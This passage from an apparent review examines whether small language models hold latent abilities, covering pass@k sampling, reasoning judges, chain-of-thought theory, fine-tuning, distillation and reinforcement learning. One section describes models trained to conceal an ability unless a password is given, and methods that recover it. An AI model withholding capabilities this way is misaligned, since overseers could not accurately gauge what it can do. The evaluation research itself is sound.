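MATH answers vary more in form, but many are also short numbers. If the answer is a whole number below 100, a random guess is right 1% of the time, which is better than the small Pythia model's average on the test. Much of its 57% could therefore be luck. On CodeContests, where it is very hard to guess a whole program that passes a set of tests, every Pythia model scored zero. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models scored zero because Pythia's training text contained too little code, which may also be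 true.

One way to separate luck from skill would be to score each model's answers to one problem against the solution to another. If a model's answers to problem 12 contain the solution to problem 40 as often as its answers to problem 40 do, the model is just producing common numbers. Coverage above that baseline would be evidence of some ability, however weak.

Correct long answers are stronger evidence of latent capability. A model that finds a correct 100-token program once in 10,000 attempts is doing far better than chance and may well have part of the skill, like the model in the earlier ten-step example that gets half of the steps right.

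Errors compound over the steps of a task, which limits how much repeated sampling can help a small model. If the model gets each step right 50% of the time, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average to complete ten steps correctly, and about a million to complete twenty. At 90% accuracy per step, it needs about eight attempts for twenty steps. Sampling can therefore make up for a small shortfall in skill on a long task or a large shortfall on a short one, but it quickly becomes impractical when the task is long and the model is weak.

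### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Defenders of pass@k reply that correct answers usually come with correct reasoning. Brown and colleagues tested this by reading 105 of Llama 3 8B's solutions to grade-school maths problems, all marked correct. The reasoning was valid in over 90% of them. Even on the five problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound and one was faulty. The other three were for a problem with a wrong answer key.

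This is good evidence that rare answers can be real solutions, but it comes from a fairly capable model on easy questions, so it is weak evidence about a model with 160 million parameters on harder ones.

Other researchers avoid the problem by keeping k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, because with a very large k, a model is more likely to reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A small k makes these lucky answers less likely, but it also hides any ability that shows up less than about once in 100 attempts.

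A more direct solution is to score the reasoning too. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@k in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if the final answer is correct and another language model approves the chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. They inspected answers from Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, which had only been pretrained, and found that it often got difficult problems right through flawed reasoning.

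The measure depends on the judge noticing errors, but Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* that the judge mostly misses them. They took 720 correct solutions to problems from maths competitions and exams, damaged them in controlled ways and gave them to three judges. The table shows how often each judge approved the damaged solutions.

| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
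|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference. The two newer judges rejected most wrong final answers, but rejected fewer when the same error ran through the whole solution. They seem to check mainly whether the answer matches the reasoning.

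With 64 attempts, the judge's veto lowered coverage by an average of 19.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 for newer and mostly smaller ones. The judge checks little more than whether the reasoning agrees with the answer, yet it still rejected many correct answers from the older models. Lucky guesses therefore seem to be a problem for weaker models, and probably a worse one for the small Pythia models, though nobody has measured this in Pythia.

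### Finding the correct answer

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. To use that answer, someone has to pick it out from the incorrect ones. Tests can check programs and proof checkers can verify formal proofs, so in those fields higher coverage means more solved problems. For example, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250.

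Ordinary maths questions have no such checker. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two methods. When Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. A vote can't pick out a correct answer that appears only twice in 10,000 attempts, because common mistakes outnumber it.

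Agreement between attempts may also be a weaker sign of correctness for models that reason at length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, agreement between an 8-billion-parameter model's answers scored 0.87 with its reasoning mode off and 0.81 with it on.

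Automatic checkers also make mistakes, and more attempts give wrong answers more chances to pass. If a model is right once in 10,000 attempts and the checker accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers, about ten wrong answers will pass for every correct one. In the software tests that Brown and colleagues used, 11.3% of the problems had checks that could give different results for the same solution, so some solutions passed by chance.

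A small model with a perfect checker can be a very useful system, but if the checker separates the right answers from the wrong ones, the ability belongs to the combination. The model alone produces the right answer occasionally, which is a much weaker form of latent capability than being able to give it on request.

### Small models trained with sampling in mind

If many cheap attempts can replace one expensive attempt, it may make sense to train a small model for longer and sample from it more. Roberts and colleagues worked out the best balance in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They added a term for the number of samples, k, to the Chinchilla law:

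L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is now the average of –log(pass@k) over a task's questions, and N and D are still parameters and training tokens. Drawing k samples takes about 2Nk FLOPs per token, so a model with a tenth of the parameters can draw ten times as many samples with the same inference budget. A second version predicts coverage directly from an estimated spread of question difficulty.

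Both versions were fitted to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Under both, the optimal model is much smaller and trained for much longer than under the Chinchilla law.

To test the forecast, they refitted the formulas to 85 existing checkpoints and used them to predict 21 new, heavily overtrained ones. The loss version was off by 2.8% on average and the coverage version by 8.4%, with both somewhat too optimistic. On all eight tasks, the best small model then beat the compute-optimal one for the same training and inference compute. These are four of the results, with sample counts that follow from the budget:

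| Task | Small, overtrained model | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage | 49.9% (37 million, 27 samples) | 27.3% (455 million, 2 samples) |
| Simple arithmetic | 57.9% (37 million, 27 samples) | 18.4% (901 million, 1 sample) |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84 million, 12 samples) | 5.8% (901 million, 1 sample) |
| Easy science questions | 0.14% (149 million, 7 samples) | 0.07% (611 million, 2 samples) |

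In the arithmetic row, the small model trained on about 115 billion tokens and the large one on fewer than 5 billion. Roberts and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on three tasks, and the advantage remained on all three.

These results show that overtraining and sampling work well together, but not that the small models learned the same things as the large ones. With 27 attempts per question, a model that got each arithmetic question right 3.2% of the time would reach about 58% coverage. The comparison also assumes that picking out the correct answer takes no compute.

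The models were small, so the tasks were very simple, typically completing "The capital of Egypt is" or subtracting two toys from five. The researchers also calculated coverage from the probability of the correct answer, without generating any text. This works for an answer of a word or two, but not for a long solution that could take many forms. Nobody has tested the law on problems that require the model itself to reason through several steps.

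The loss formula can't hold for very large k either. Its size and data terms stay the same however many samples the model draws, but the actual loss goes to zero for any model that gives the right answers nonzero probability. The coverage version has the correct limit.

### How written steps add computation

Instead of making more attempts, a model can use extra compute to reason for longer in each one. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) counts the total tokens in all attempts separately from the sequential tokens, which a model must produce one after another. A hundred attempts of 1,000 tokens each and one attempt of 100,000 tokens have the same total, but the long attempt has a hundred times as many sequential tokens.

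The difference matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A model with 12 layers carries out 12 rounds of processing before it produces each token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it has to answer immediately, it cannot do any calculation that needs more than 12 rounds in a row.

Each token the model writes becomes part of its input and passes through all the layers again. With 100 intermediate tokens, the model can chain up to 1,200 rounds. Only the written token gets from the last layer back to the first, so the model has to put its intermediate results into words or symbols.

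Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the question lists 1,000 shuffles of the cups. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the shuffles within its layers. If the first layer can combine the shuffles in pairs, the second can combine those pairs, and so on, then 1,000 shuffles take 10 layers and a million take 20. A long enough list needs more layers than the model has. A model that writes down the ball's position after every shuffle only has to do one easy step at a time, however long the list is.

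*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can, with T written steps, solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. (A Boolean circuit is a network of simple operations, called gates, on ones and zeros.) The transformer's numbers can have fixed precision, and its width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. Without written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve only problems in the class AC0, which circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input's length.

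In experiments, writing out intermediate steps made transformers much more accurate at composing permutations, repeated squaring and computing a circuit's output, especially transformers with few layers.

Inference compute can therefore add an ability as well as reveal one. A small model may be unable to represent the solution to a task if it answers immediately, but able to if it can write intermediate steps first. Repeated sampling alone can't add an ability this way, because 10,000 immediate answers all come from the same shallow calculation. Layer requirements, such as the one for the retrieval task with stacked attention heads, may likewise apply only to answers given in one pass.

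The theorem shows what some setting of the weights could do. A real model still has to learn which steps to write, and a small model may fail at that for the same reasons it fails at other tasks.

### Whether the theory still holds

Some of these limits have been proved without relying on unproved assumptions. AC0 circuits can't compute whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones, so transformers with fixed depth and fixed precision can't either, unless they write intermediate steps. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved such limits for multi-layer transformers in 2024.

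Other results depend on unproven assumptions. If a transformer's precision can grow with the length of its input, the problems it can solve without written steps are known to fall within a larger class called TC0, whose circuits can also compute majorities. Proving that such a transformer can't follow the cups requires assuming that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) therefore describes the classes reachable with written steps as only "believed to be significantly more powerful".

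AI systems have recently overturned several long-standing assumptions in this field, so this one should be checked too. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* described strong lower bounds for TC0 as a central open problem in June 2026. An online list of open problems also had an entry on separating TC0 from NC1, called *TC0 wires*, which was last checked on 10 August.

In the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which is about how long certain problems take to solve (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). The blog Computational Complexity (2026) also reported a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about algebraic formulas. Neither result settles whether TC0 equals NC1.

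A proof that they are equal would weaken the conditional part of the theory, but not the theorem about what written steps make possible. It would also change little for actual small models, since a circuit of fixed depth could still need more layers than those models have.

### Small reasoning models against larger ones

Small models trained to reason at length now do very well in competition maths. Taşaltı and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, which appeared at about the same time as the models. With a limit of about 65,000 tokens per answer, the 4-billion-parameter model was right in 75.4% of single attempts and the 9-billion-parameter model in 84.5%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

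With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the same models scored 10.5% and 16.2%. They reached the limit before finishing in 84% to 90% of attempts, and unfinished answers count as wrong. Most of the difference from the scores above therefore comes from answers being cut off, rather than from any change in what the models could work out.

These scores also make the gap between long and shorter reasoning look larger than it is. With their long reasoning mode turned off, the two models still averaged 91.7% coverage with 64 attempts under the lower limit, compared with 6% for random guessing. Long reasoning seems mainly to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites a similar finding by Snell and colleagues that well-used inference compute lets a small model beat one fourteen times larger on problems the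 small model can partly solve.

Longer answers aren't always better. Agarwal and colleagues compared the shorter and longer answers that eight models gave to AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models.

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
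| R1-32B | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |

On hard problems, Qwen3-32B's longer answers were twice as accurate as its shorter ones, and nearly as accurate as the short answers of a model with almost four times as many parameters. R1-32B, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, was no more accurate in its longer answers and remained much less accurate than DeepSeek-R1. The models chose how long their answers were, so a long answer may mean the model was stuck, and these figures don't show what would happen if a model were made to continue.

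Other work suggests that additional inference compute has diminishing returns. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, found that additional reasoning tokens helped less at higher budgets, and that models sometimes abandoned correct answers when they kept reasoning. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), 97% of the models used significantly more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, often because they repeated the same reasoning until they reached the token limit.

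The length of a reasoning chain may not be the main obstacle for small models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 models on simple chains of up to 128 steps. An 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 got 70% of the longest chains right, and a 20-billion-parameter model correctly solved every chain it finished within the token limit. Both small and large models could generally follow a long chain as long as each step was clear. This fits the theory that writing out steps makes a clear chain easy to follow.

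Small models do worse when a problem depends on something they never learned. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that longer reasoning can't supply missing knowledge, so a small model needs to recognise what it doesn't know and look it up. When the researchers provided the relevant information, models could solve problems that had been beyond them, but larger models still used the information better.

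LittleLearner's results point the same way, since more sampling soon stopped helping with mathematics that its training text had left out.

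## Fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning

Repeated sampling shows only what a model occasionally does in response to ordinary prompts. If the weights support an ability that such prompts never trigger, even 10,000 samples may miss it. To find such an ability, researchers have to intervene inside the network or train it a little more, and then show that the intervention or training didn't create the ability.

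### Small blue circles

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a latent capability in an image generator. They trained it on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, along with numbers describing the colour and size. They then requested small blue circles, which were not in the training data. A model can draw these only if it has learned to control colour and size separately.

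They plotted the model's progress in what they call concept space, a chart with one axis for each property. At each checkpoint, a classifier judged the colour and size of the generated pictures, and the model's position on each axis was the share of pictures with that property right. On requests for small blue circles, the model first moved towards one of the kinds it had already seen, with one property right and the other wrong. Its path then turned sharply towards the correct combination, while most of its pictures were still wrong.

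Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already draw small blue circles at this turn, and tried two ways of getting it to do so. In one, they strengthened or weakened the internal signal for a property such as "blue". In the other, they exaggerated the request, for example by changing a colour of 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. Neither method worked before the turn, but both worked from about step 6,000 in all five runs. Ordinary requests did not work until about step 8,000, and in some runs they never worked.

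Between those two points in training, the ability was present but unexpressed. Exaggerated requests are better evidence of this than transplanting attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints, because they use nothing learned later in training. The model mostly still had to learn to connect requests to what it could already draw. When Park and colleagues gave earlier checkpoints the final version of the module that processes requests, ordinary requests began to work at about the same training step as the other two methods did.

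The delay was longer with photographs of celebrities. Internal interventions could make a model trained without any photographs of women with hats produce them from about step 500,000, but prompting it still didn't work after 2 million steps.

These experiments show that an ability can stay hidden for much of a training run. Park and colleagues didn't compare model sizes, however, so the results don't show that small models have the abilities of large ones in hidden form. The ability also stayed hidden for only about 2,000 steps in the successful runs with circles.

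### Hidden abilities in language models

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tested ways to elicit it without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting a few examples in the prompt worked fairly well, as did writing the beginning of the model's answer. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals much as Park and colleagues did, was not effective.

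So if an intervention fails, the ability may still be there. But someone had trained these models not to show their abilities, and an ability that ordinary training leaves unexpressed may be easier or harder to bring out.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters achieved up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands achieved 95% of it. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold no more information than 400 characters of plain text. That leaves very little room for a new skill, so the rest of the network must already have supported most of what the improved model did. Some of the improvement may still come from learning how to format answers.

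### Moving the point of emergence

The most relevant fine-tuning experiment for small models is in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They plotted scores on each task against pretraining loss and fitted a line that is flat at first and then rises:

score = A × max(E – L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability emerges, and A is the slope afterwards. E, the point of emergence, is the loss at which scores start to rise. With only a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored near chance on exam questions (MMLU) and grade-school maths (GSM8K), while the larger models improved by the end of training.

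Fine-tuning on a task raised the pretraining loss at which models begin to score above chance, so weaker checkpoints could do so too. More fine-tuning data raised it further. At equal pretraining loss, the shift was the same for all three model sizes, which fits Du and colleagues' view that loss matters more than size. After full fine-tuning, every checkpoint scored above chance on a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

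The shift was regular enough to use for forecasting. Snell and colleagues modelled E as a power of the logarithm of the number of fine-tuning examples. They extrapolated from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints down to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which larger models would improve without fine-tuning. The prediction was within 0.1 of the actual loss on all four tasks. It worked on MMLU and GSM8K for models with about four times the pretraining compute of those used to make it, and on the other two tasks for models with about twice as much.

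On APPS, a hard programming test, fine-tuning also moved the point of emergence towards weaker models, this time among much larger models. Without fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved 0.16% of the problems. A near-zero score can therefore understate what a model of any size could do after a little training.

Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up its development. A few examples should be enough to bring out an ability that is already complete, so the effect of adding more data suggests that the model learns at least part of the ability during fine-tuning.

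Their other tests don't settle the question. Prefix tuning, which trains extra inputs placed before the prompt without changing the model's weights, didn't move the point of emergence. LoRA fine-tuning at rank 1, the smallest change LoRA can make to each weight matrix, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning. Even a rank-1 change can store new material, so this result suggests elicitation but doesn't establish it. For a matrix of 3,200 by 3,200 weights, the change has 6,400 adjustable numbers. A model with 3 billion parameters has about 200 large matrices, so the total can exceed a million. LoRA adapters store roughly 2 bits per parameter in measurements, so the changes could hold more than 2 million bits.

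### Counting what fine-tuning adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns during fine-tuning. They record the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it, then subtract the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length, measured in bits if the loss uses base-2 logarithms.

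Suppose two models start by guessing on questions with four options, at a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end up perfect. One gets everything right after a single example, so its excess description length is 2 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its excess description length is about 1,000 bits. Both have the same scores before and after training, but the first model probably had the ability already and only needed to find out what to do, while the second probably had to learn it.

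*Bits That Count* tested real language models on arithmetic, science questions and other tasks. It reports that models that already had the relevant knowledge needed orders of magnitude less information to reach a given performance than models that lacked it, and that sometimes a single example was enough.

The shape of the learning curve can also help distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching it. If a task has 50 separate parts and each example covers one at random, a model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues expect the gain per example to rise as a model being taught approaches full coverage. But the measure also depends on the training method, so a very low learning rate could make elicitation look like teaching.

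Three further controls would make Snell and colleagues' result easier to interpret:

- **Very few examples:** if eight examples move the point of emergence as far as 800, the model probably had the ability already.
- **Unrelated examples:** training on questions in the same format but with random answers would show how much of the gain comes from format. Snell and colleagues allow for some of this. For example, always giving the most common GSM8K answer scores 2.6%.
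- **Held-out skills:** if fine-tuning on law questions also raises chemistry scores, the new examples can't have supplied the chemistry. For MMLU, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on the official test questions and evaluated on the validation questions, which cover the same subjects.

LittleLearner would be a useful comparison because its pretraining text contained almost no algebra. If an ordinary small model needs as many examples to learn algebra as LittleLearner does, pretraining probably gave it little latent ability in algebra.

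### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation from a larger model can help distinguish tasks a small model can't represent from tasks it can represent but doesn't learn by itself. If the small model succeeds after distillation, some setting of its weights performs the task, and its earlier training failed to find one. Success doesn't necessarily mean that the small model already had the ability, because the teacher's answers may contain methods that were new to it. It also doesn't mean that longer pretraining would have worked, because distillation is a different kind of training.

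DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model (2025) compares distillation with direct reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On AIME 2024, the reinforcement learning model solved 47.0% of the problems in single attempts, and the distilled model solved 72.6%. Both models were the same size, so the lower score wasn't due to a limit on what a 32-billion-parameter model can represent.

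Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a similar advantage at 7 billion parameters. A model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. Distillation therefore did more than make the base model's existing solutions more frequent.

Much smaller models can also learn from strong teachers, though less reliably. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024. But *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters don't benefit consistently from a strong teacher's long solutions, and often do better with shorter, simpler ones. If distillation fails, the small model may still be able to represent the task, because the teaching may have been unsuitable for a model of its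 size.

Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's prediction that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller". Karpathy argues that ordinary text mixes demonstrations of thinking with vast numbers of facts, so models waste capacity on memorising the internet. Large models can help rewrite this text into better training material for the next generation. He expects even GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, would be very capable if trained on a perfect dataset, though it might forget some facts about chemistry.

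The distillation results support part of this, since they show that better training data lets a network do more. The exception for chemistry also fits the evidence that storage limits affect facts more than skills. But the claim about GPT-2 is still an untested prediction, because nobody has built the perfect training set.

### Rewards for correct answers

A model can also learn from its own attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes several answers to a problem, and an automatic checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. A common method called GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

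advantage = (reward – average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is –0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then can't learn from the rewards, even though the problems it always gets wrong are the ones that most require new ability.

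The chance of getting a reward falls quickly as problems get harder for the model:

| Success rate per answer | Groups of eight with a correct answer | Average number of groups until the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 2 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1,250 |

This is a particular problem for very small models. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model had an average success rate of 0.27% on MATH, so at most about 2% of its groups would contain a correct answer. Many of those answers could be lucky guesses, and rewarding them would reinforce any faulty reasoning that led to them.

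Each rewarded success during reinforcement learning makes the next one more likely, so a model that starts with a success rate of 0.01% could appear to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. A sudden jump therefore doesn't show that the model started with no ability.

### When the original model overtakes

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning teaches models new solutions or makes existing ones more frequent. For maths, they compared the original and trained versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They also tested models on programming and on problems with images. They allowed up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the test.

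The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a set of university-level science and maths problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

They also followed Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters during training on 2,000 competition problems, testing it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

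| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score on new problems but lowered its coverage of them. Most of the gain in single-attempt score came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model mainly got better at its training problems. With 128 problems per step, it had trained on each one about 29 times by step 450, so overfitting may explain some of the drop in coverage of new problems. But coverage of the training problems also fell, from 67.2% to 64.3%, which overfitting doesn't explain.

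Coverage doesn't always fall. On MATH500, an easier test, coverage at 256 attempts rose from 96.2% to 97.2% in the first 150 training steps before falling to 95.4%. One of the six reinforcement learning methods that Yue and colleagues compared slightly raised coverage on all three sets of problems.

The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses can raise scores on a test with short numerical answers, but the result was similar on one set of programming problems, where guessing is very hard. The original model solved 23 of those problems and the trained one solved 20, only one of which the original had not solved.

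For these models, reinforcement learning mostly increased how often they produced correct solutions that the original model could already produce but rarely did. It also left much of that ability unexpressed. On the new competition problems, the trained models' single-attempt scores were more than 40 points below the share of problems the original model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

### Can rewards create a new skill?

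Wen and colleagues dispute this conclusion, arguing that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning and not just correct answers. But their evidence depends on a judge that misses most reasoning errors. A more direct objection is that Yue and colleagues may have stopped training too early or used the wrong problems.

Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 study, ProRL, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original had failed at in every attempt. The result matters for the hypothesis because the model is small, although it had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 by distillation.

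*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes long plateaus followed by sudden success during reinforcement learning. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters learned a family of program-writing puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls this way, and a 14-billion-parameter model from another model family showed the same pattern. The paper presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. It may be, but the same curve could appear if the original models already succeeded on rare attempts, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often they succeeded over a very large number of attempts. When training continued too long, performance on the first set of puzzles eventually collapsed.

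#### Combining skills

A model might have two skills and still be unable to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate maths skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports more success with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and some of their solutions had new structures. The models learned solutions that split the work evenly before they learned ones with long, lopsided chains of operations, and some lopsided forms remained difficult.

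*Select and Improve* (2026) may explain why the results differ. The experiment used chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer fed into the next. If the initial fine-tuning included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five. Without these examples, reinforcement learning made no difference, even though the model could already solve each problem separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. A likely explanation is that the two-problem examples made correct longer chains just common enough to earn rewards.

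*Composition-RL* (2026) tested a similar idea on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. After training on two-part maths problems, the smallest model solved 69.4% of three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the model could evidently already combine parts to some extent. If its errors on the three parts were independent, raising its accuracy on each part from 74% to 89% would explain the whole gain. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks improves the separate skills, but practising the skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

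### A few worked solutions

Cai and colleagues tried to get rewards on problems that a model never solves. They used five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem and chose 20 to 43 problems that the model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to these problems, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems.

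The new method raised average coverage at 256 attempts across three maths tests by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The difference was largest for Llama 3.1 on MATH500, where the new method raised coverage from 73.6% to 88.0% and ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it to 55.4%. For Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary reinforcement learning gave better coverage on two of the three tests.

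The size of the average gain is uncertain. In three of the 15 comparisons, the paper's full pass@k curves end 10 points lower than its main results. Using the curves' values instead would reduce the average gain to about 7.8 points.

By the paper's count, the original models failed to solve 538 problems, and the new method solved 226 of them. This overstates the effect of training, because failing 256 times doesn't mean a model can't solve a problem. If a model has a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time, and a second set of 256 attempts would solve just over half of the problems missed this way without any training. Another 38 problems went from solved to unsolved, so the net improvement was 188. Even that may be too high, because the paper counts 86 unsolved problems for one model, but the reported scores imply only 53.

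Some of the gain may come from finishing more answers within the token limit. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in single attempts at the start of training, which is surprisingly poor for a model of this kind. The Qwen3.5 models scored far lower when a token limit cut off most of their answers. If a limit also cut off the distilled model's answers, training could raise coverage simply by making them shorter.

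Even so, gains at 256 attempts on most of the tests suggest that reinforcement learning isn't necessarily limited to solutions the original model already finds. But the teacher's solutions also supplied new material, and Cai and colleagues didn't test them without the reinforcement learning that followed, so it's unclear from their results how much each contributed.

Much of the disagreement is explained by whether the model ever produces a correct answer that can be rewarded. Rewards can make success common if the model occasionally succeeds, but a model that never does needs easier problems, partial credit or a teacher's example. A small model succeeds less often, so it probably depends more on this kind of help.

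There is little direct evidence for very small models. Yue and colleagues' own experiments start at 7 billion parameters, as do Cai and colleagues'. The gains on program-writing puzzles and combined problems were found in models as small as 4 billion parameters, and ProRL's gains at 1.5 billion. Yue and colleagues cite one earlier experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, in which coverage on grade-school maths fell quickly during reinforcement learning and didn't recover.
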